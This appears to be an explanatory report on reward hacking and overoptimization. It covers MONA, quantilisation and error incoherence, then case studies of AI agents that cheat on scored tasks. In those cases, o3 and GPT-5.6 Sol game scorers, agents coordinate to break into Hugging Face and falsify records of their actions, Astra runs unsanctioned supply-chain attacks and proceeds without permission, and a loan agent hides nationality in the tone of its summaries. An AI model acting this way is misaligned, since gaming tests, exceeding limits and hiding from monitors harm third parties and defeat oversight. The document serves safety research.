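*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted them about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

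Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from *M* comparisons and the policy may move a divergence *K* from its start, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

The derivation uses a simplified problem in which answers have independent, normally distributed qualities. With any method, *M* comparisons provide only enough information to find an answer up to a certain quality, so moving further from the starting policy brings no benefit once the distance *K* exceeds about ln *M*. Doubling the useful distance would require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000.

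Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the labels were free of noise, and about 95–96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to ln *M* fitted almost as well as one proportional to its square root. On both curves, more data helps, but ever more slowly. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a reward model in place of people, and they tested an idealised version of reinforcement learning rather than actual training.

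### Shortening the horizon of training

Better reward models reduce the flaws that an optimiser can exploit. Another approach is to limit the optimiser. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits how far ahead training makes an agent look. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action earns nothing by itself but sets up a high reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such preparation because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) credits it only with

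$$r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer must give without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. The shorter horizon in MONA protects the designers from errors in the reward, much as it protected the agent from model errors in the research on planning with a learned model.

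Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments:

- In the programming task, a language model writes tests and then code that has to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made bad code look good.
- In the loan task, a language model summarises an application without mentioning nationality, then decides using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow does so 70% of the time.
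- In the camera task, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and push in both.

The camera task gives a reward of 1 per box and −0.01 per step. If the honest solution takes 10 steps, it earns 0.90. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 30 steps, that earns 1.70, so a planner with a long enough horizon will block the camera.

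MONA prevented the reward hacking in all three environments. In the programming task, its agents earned less of the measured reward than ordinary agents but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the loan task, ordinary agents wrote more favourable summaries of the same finances for some nationalities, so the later decision could depend on nationality even if the summary didn't mention it. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced these agents' performance but did not affect MONA's agents.

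In one run of the loan task, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and it still hid the information in the tone of the summary. They think the language model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce hidden signals, but not that the penalty caused the hiding.

In the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon directly. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough to produce the intended behaviour, and long horizons led the agent to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons let it do so without blocking the camera.

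MONA fails if the approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the agent made the decision, and approval of the summary depended on the copy's success. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and the reward hacking returned. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests.

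Agents trained with MONA do not learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see, which limits their performance. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo the move in its second game against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing the reward are enough. Their evidence is limited to small tasks. Both language-model tasks have only two steps, and in the programming task they prompted the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

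### Choosing at random among good actions

Quantilisation limits the search itself. The planner starts from a trusted policy, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to the trusted policy's probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at MIRI, a research institute, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results.

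The guarantee follows from one observation. If *q* is 0.1, the planner discards 90% of the trusted policy's probability and scales up the rest tenfold, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody thought to put in the objective, this gives

$$E_{\text{quantiliser}}[\text{cost}] \le \frac{1}{q}\, E_{\text{trusted}}[\text{cost}]$$

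Suppose a person would choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability, and one of them causes 100 units of damage. The expected damage is 0.1. If the flawed objective ranks that plan first, a planner that maximises the score always chooses it and causes 100 units of damage. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 chooses among the top 100 plans, so its expected damage is 1. With *q* = 0.01, the expected damage is 10. Taylor showed that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

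Choosing the best of *n* answers has a similar limit, since it can make an answer at most *n* times as likely as it would be in a single sample, but this limit gives little protection when *n* is 60,000.

The bound's usefulness depends on the trusted policy. If that policy carries a small risk of disaster, a quantiliser may multiply the risk by 1/*q*. A quantiliser also cannot choose an action that no person would take, however good it is. Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If an agent quantilises ten decisions in a row with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted policy. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. A planner could instead quantilise once over whole plans, but it would then need a trusted distribution over them.

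### Do failures become more random?

The experiments with flawed rewards suggest that stronger agents can fail in a consistent way, like the traffic agent that stops its cars. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of capable language models look like this or more like accidents. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

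Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts at the same question. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For example, two models might each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. One is always right on four-fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so its incoherence is 0%. The other has an 80% chance of being right on every question. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 80%.

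Hägele and colleagues gave science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to several language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also much less consistent than shorter ones, although about as accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer probably doesn't fully explain the result.

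In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. Setting models to reason longer usually made them slightly more consistent, so length itself may not cause inconsistency, and an unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is struggling. Averaging several answers also reduced the variance, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken.

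Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper confuses its technical definition of "incoherent" with the everyday meaning, and that the experiments do not justify conclusions about future alignment problems. A second reply, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. A third, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main finding but argues that the paper's measure of incoherence combines failures with different causes and remedies.

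The measure is also a proportion, so it can rise while a model improves. A critic gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked whether its high incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in. His reply is reasonable for this example, but that model is safe because its bias is tiny, and a high share of variance would not be reassuring if the bias were large too. He also expects measured trends of this kind to predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments do.

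The findings are compatible with those on flawed rewards, because the tasks had correct answers and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched them reasonably well. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. Making models more capable may reduce the first part and the variance, but it can't correct the objective. They therefore worry that, where the objective is badly specified, its flaws would come to make up most of the remaining error.

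## Language-model agents that cheat or exceed their task: cases from 2025 and 2026

Pan and colleagues designed both the flaw in their agents' reward and the test for it, so they could measure how far the flaw led the agents away from the intended goal. Language-model agents now work for hours or days on programming and security tasks, and developers sometimes find out only afterwards what behavior their scoring encouraged. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at another company. Cases like this are more realistic than the controlled experiments but harder to interpret, because several things went wrong at once.

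### What training on scored tasks encourages

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and developers can train agents in a similar way. They give the language model a task and a computer, the model issues a long series of commands, and a program scores the result, for example by running hidden tests. Training credits the final reward to the whole series, so the agent can learn to prepare many steps ahead for a cheat as well as for a real solution, as ordinary agents did in the MONA experiments.

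The incentive to cheat is strongest on tasks the agent can't do, because policy gradient methods reinforce an action in proportion to how much its reward exceeds the expected reward. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If the agent honestly passes a task 90% of the time, a successful cheat earns only 0.1 more than expected. If it almost never passes, a successful cheat earns nearly 1 more than expected, so training reinforces cheating about ten times as strongly. An agent that reports that a task is impossible earns 0, the same as one that tries everything and fails, so it gains nothing by stopping.

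Developers also train language models to follow instructions and respect users' wishes. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that this may not be enough, because METR's test tasks probably resemble the automatically scored training environments more than the ones that teach compliance. The models aren't rewarded for their scores in METR's tests, so METR treats cheating there as evidence of what they learned in training.

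### Cheating that the agent can recognise

METR's 2025 findings mostly concern o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of METR's test tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, which tests AI research. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated at some point in every run. In RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring program, which may have prompted it to cheat and made the program easier to exploit. But RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different software around the model.

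The cheats resembled the kernel exploits that evolutionary search had found. When asked to write a fast kernel, for instance, o3 returned the answer that the scoring program had already computed. But o3 could often identify its cheating as wrong. The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, so it could not identify finishing as what people wanted. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the kernel followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

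METR tested four additions to the prompt on one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. This suggests that o3 had not simply misunderstood the task. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thinks it could probably detect that this story was contrived.

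A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot repeated the experiment on a similar scale. As before, o3 cheated in all ten runs and clearer instructions did not help, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. One interpretation is that o3 responds more to what affects its score than to what the user wants. Ten runs with one wording can't establish that, and the participant describes the warning's effect as brittle.

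METR may have missed many cases of cheating. In one set of runs, inspecting unusually high scores found three that cheated and having another language model read the transcripts found four, but the two methods together found five. METR warns that penalising an agent whenever the language-model monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, so it prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then repair them.

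### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

By June 2026, cheating was common enough to make one estimate of a model's abilities unreliable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This is unrelated to how many steps ahead a planner looks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same ReAct software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

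| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. When the model cheats on a task, METR can't tell whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model and counting it as a success may overestimate it. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The highest figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models.

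METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR could be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts language models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

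ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks unintentionally had no solution, because the program could not be exploited through the specified vulnerability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks. This is 22% of the total, less than the developers' estimate, perhaps because OpenAI's version accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

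On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service it shared with other agents, and some of them replied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

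The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but provide information for the rest. The agents also agreed on rules, such as announcing a risky step and giving others time to veto it, though one agent waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead.

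Around 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most of them on 11 July. According to a technical report from OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had shut them out by 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

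Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended vulnerability, so they spent the following days looking for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include it, and OpenAI points out that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

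The agents planned around a scorer that did not exist, which was a model error in addition to whatever was wrong with their objective. Longer planning made the consequences worse, since an agent that ran out of time on the first evening and submitted its computed flag would have passed without attacking anyone.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not even have considered this cheating. METR's later investigation found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so many evidently wanted both. About 60 seemed to be motivated primarily by understanding the scorer, and about 30 by finding solutions or records. These counts are rough, since a language model classified the transcripts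 and METR did not check the classifications in detail. OpenAI's August account still lists looking up solutions as a primary motive.

In the transcripts, METR found many agents that recognised the attack as outside their task, and none that concluded the task was meant to include it. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally had an effect. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Only three to six agents in the whole dataset considered alerting a human, and none did.

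At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In their written reasoning, they almost always said the purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found little sign of attempts to deceive people.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had unusual access for the investigation, spending six days at OpenAI, but the company set the dates to be covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Sol sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators about the behaviour of agents like itself.

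### Two models with many differences

On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on.

If a test counts only completed attacks, skill alone can raise the rate, so a higher rate does not show that better planning made the behaviour more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, and that the weaker model succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the stronger one in 80%. They would complete attacks in 6% and 24% of runs, although both exceed their task equally often.

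Astra also differs from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in much more than planning. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes changes to its alignment training that range from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. With only two models to compare, any difference in their training could explain the result. To isolate the effect of planning, researchers would have to vary only planning, for example by giving the same model different search budgets.

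In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, according to the company's safety overview. Both findings could be correct, since a model can behave better overall and worse in one kind of simulation. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the system card also includes unfavourable independent tests, in which Astra invented false identities and sometimes asked for permission, received none and continued anyway. OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, mostly when researchers told them to try. METR's earlier warning is relevant here because a lower rate of detected violations is less reassuring when a model can hide them.

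The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence, from within a single model, that more planning makes such behaviour more likely. OpenAI says that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning drove most of the activity, and that some took greater risks as they reasoned for longer. However, an agent with an impossible task keeps going longer because it never finishes, so the task may have caused both the long reasoning and the risk-taking.

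### Flawed objective, misunderstanding or bad test

One explanation for these cases is that the agents skilfully pursued a flawed objective, which was to get a high score by any means. The best evidence comes from a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI later found that attempts to find hidden files, inspect the evaluation code and probe the limits of the system had become more common during the run, and that training had then reinforced them. o3's answers about its own plans are also consistent with this explanation, as is the fact that clearer instructions made little difference to its behaviour.

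But a desire for a high score doesn't explain why agents sacrificed their own tasks to help others. OpenAI believes the agents began communicating without authorisation because they generalised from training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, the cooperation is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to reward hacking, because cooperating was useful in training and the agents kept doing it in a setting where their designers wanted them to work alone.

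The agents may also have misunderstood the limits of their task. METR notes that a model may treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task is to break into something. On some tasks, o3 wrote that its cheating was what the user wanted. At Hugging Face, agents received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent identified an action as unauthorised and paused, and another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Misunderstanding can explain some of the behaviour, but not the many cases in which agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway.

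There is also strong evidence that badly configured tests contributed. Most of the agents' discussion on the message board was about impossible tasks. The problem had started by May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. The agent reasoned at length and then tried to get around the restriction. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it, the first step towards a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and decided to let the run continue.

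AISI had a similar incident in July, during 122 test runs with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and some acted against real targets. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found this unsurprising because AISI had also disabled the developers' filters. AISI accepts part of this criticism. In Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the institute says that configuration errors led some agents to conclude wrongly that their task had no permitted solution, and that near-impossible tasks probably encourage agents to break the rules. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

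Those runs are the best evidence against blaming the tests alone. Even when a task is impossible, an agent could report that it found no solution. Removing impossible tasks from the tests would probably prevent many incidents, but agents will also meet such tasks in ordinary work, where a file may be missing or a user may ask for something that can't be done.
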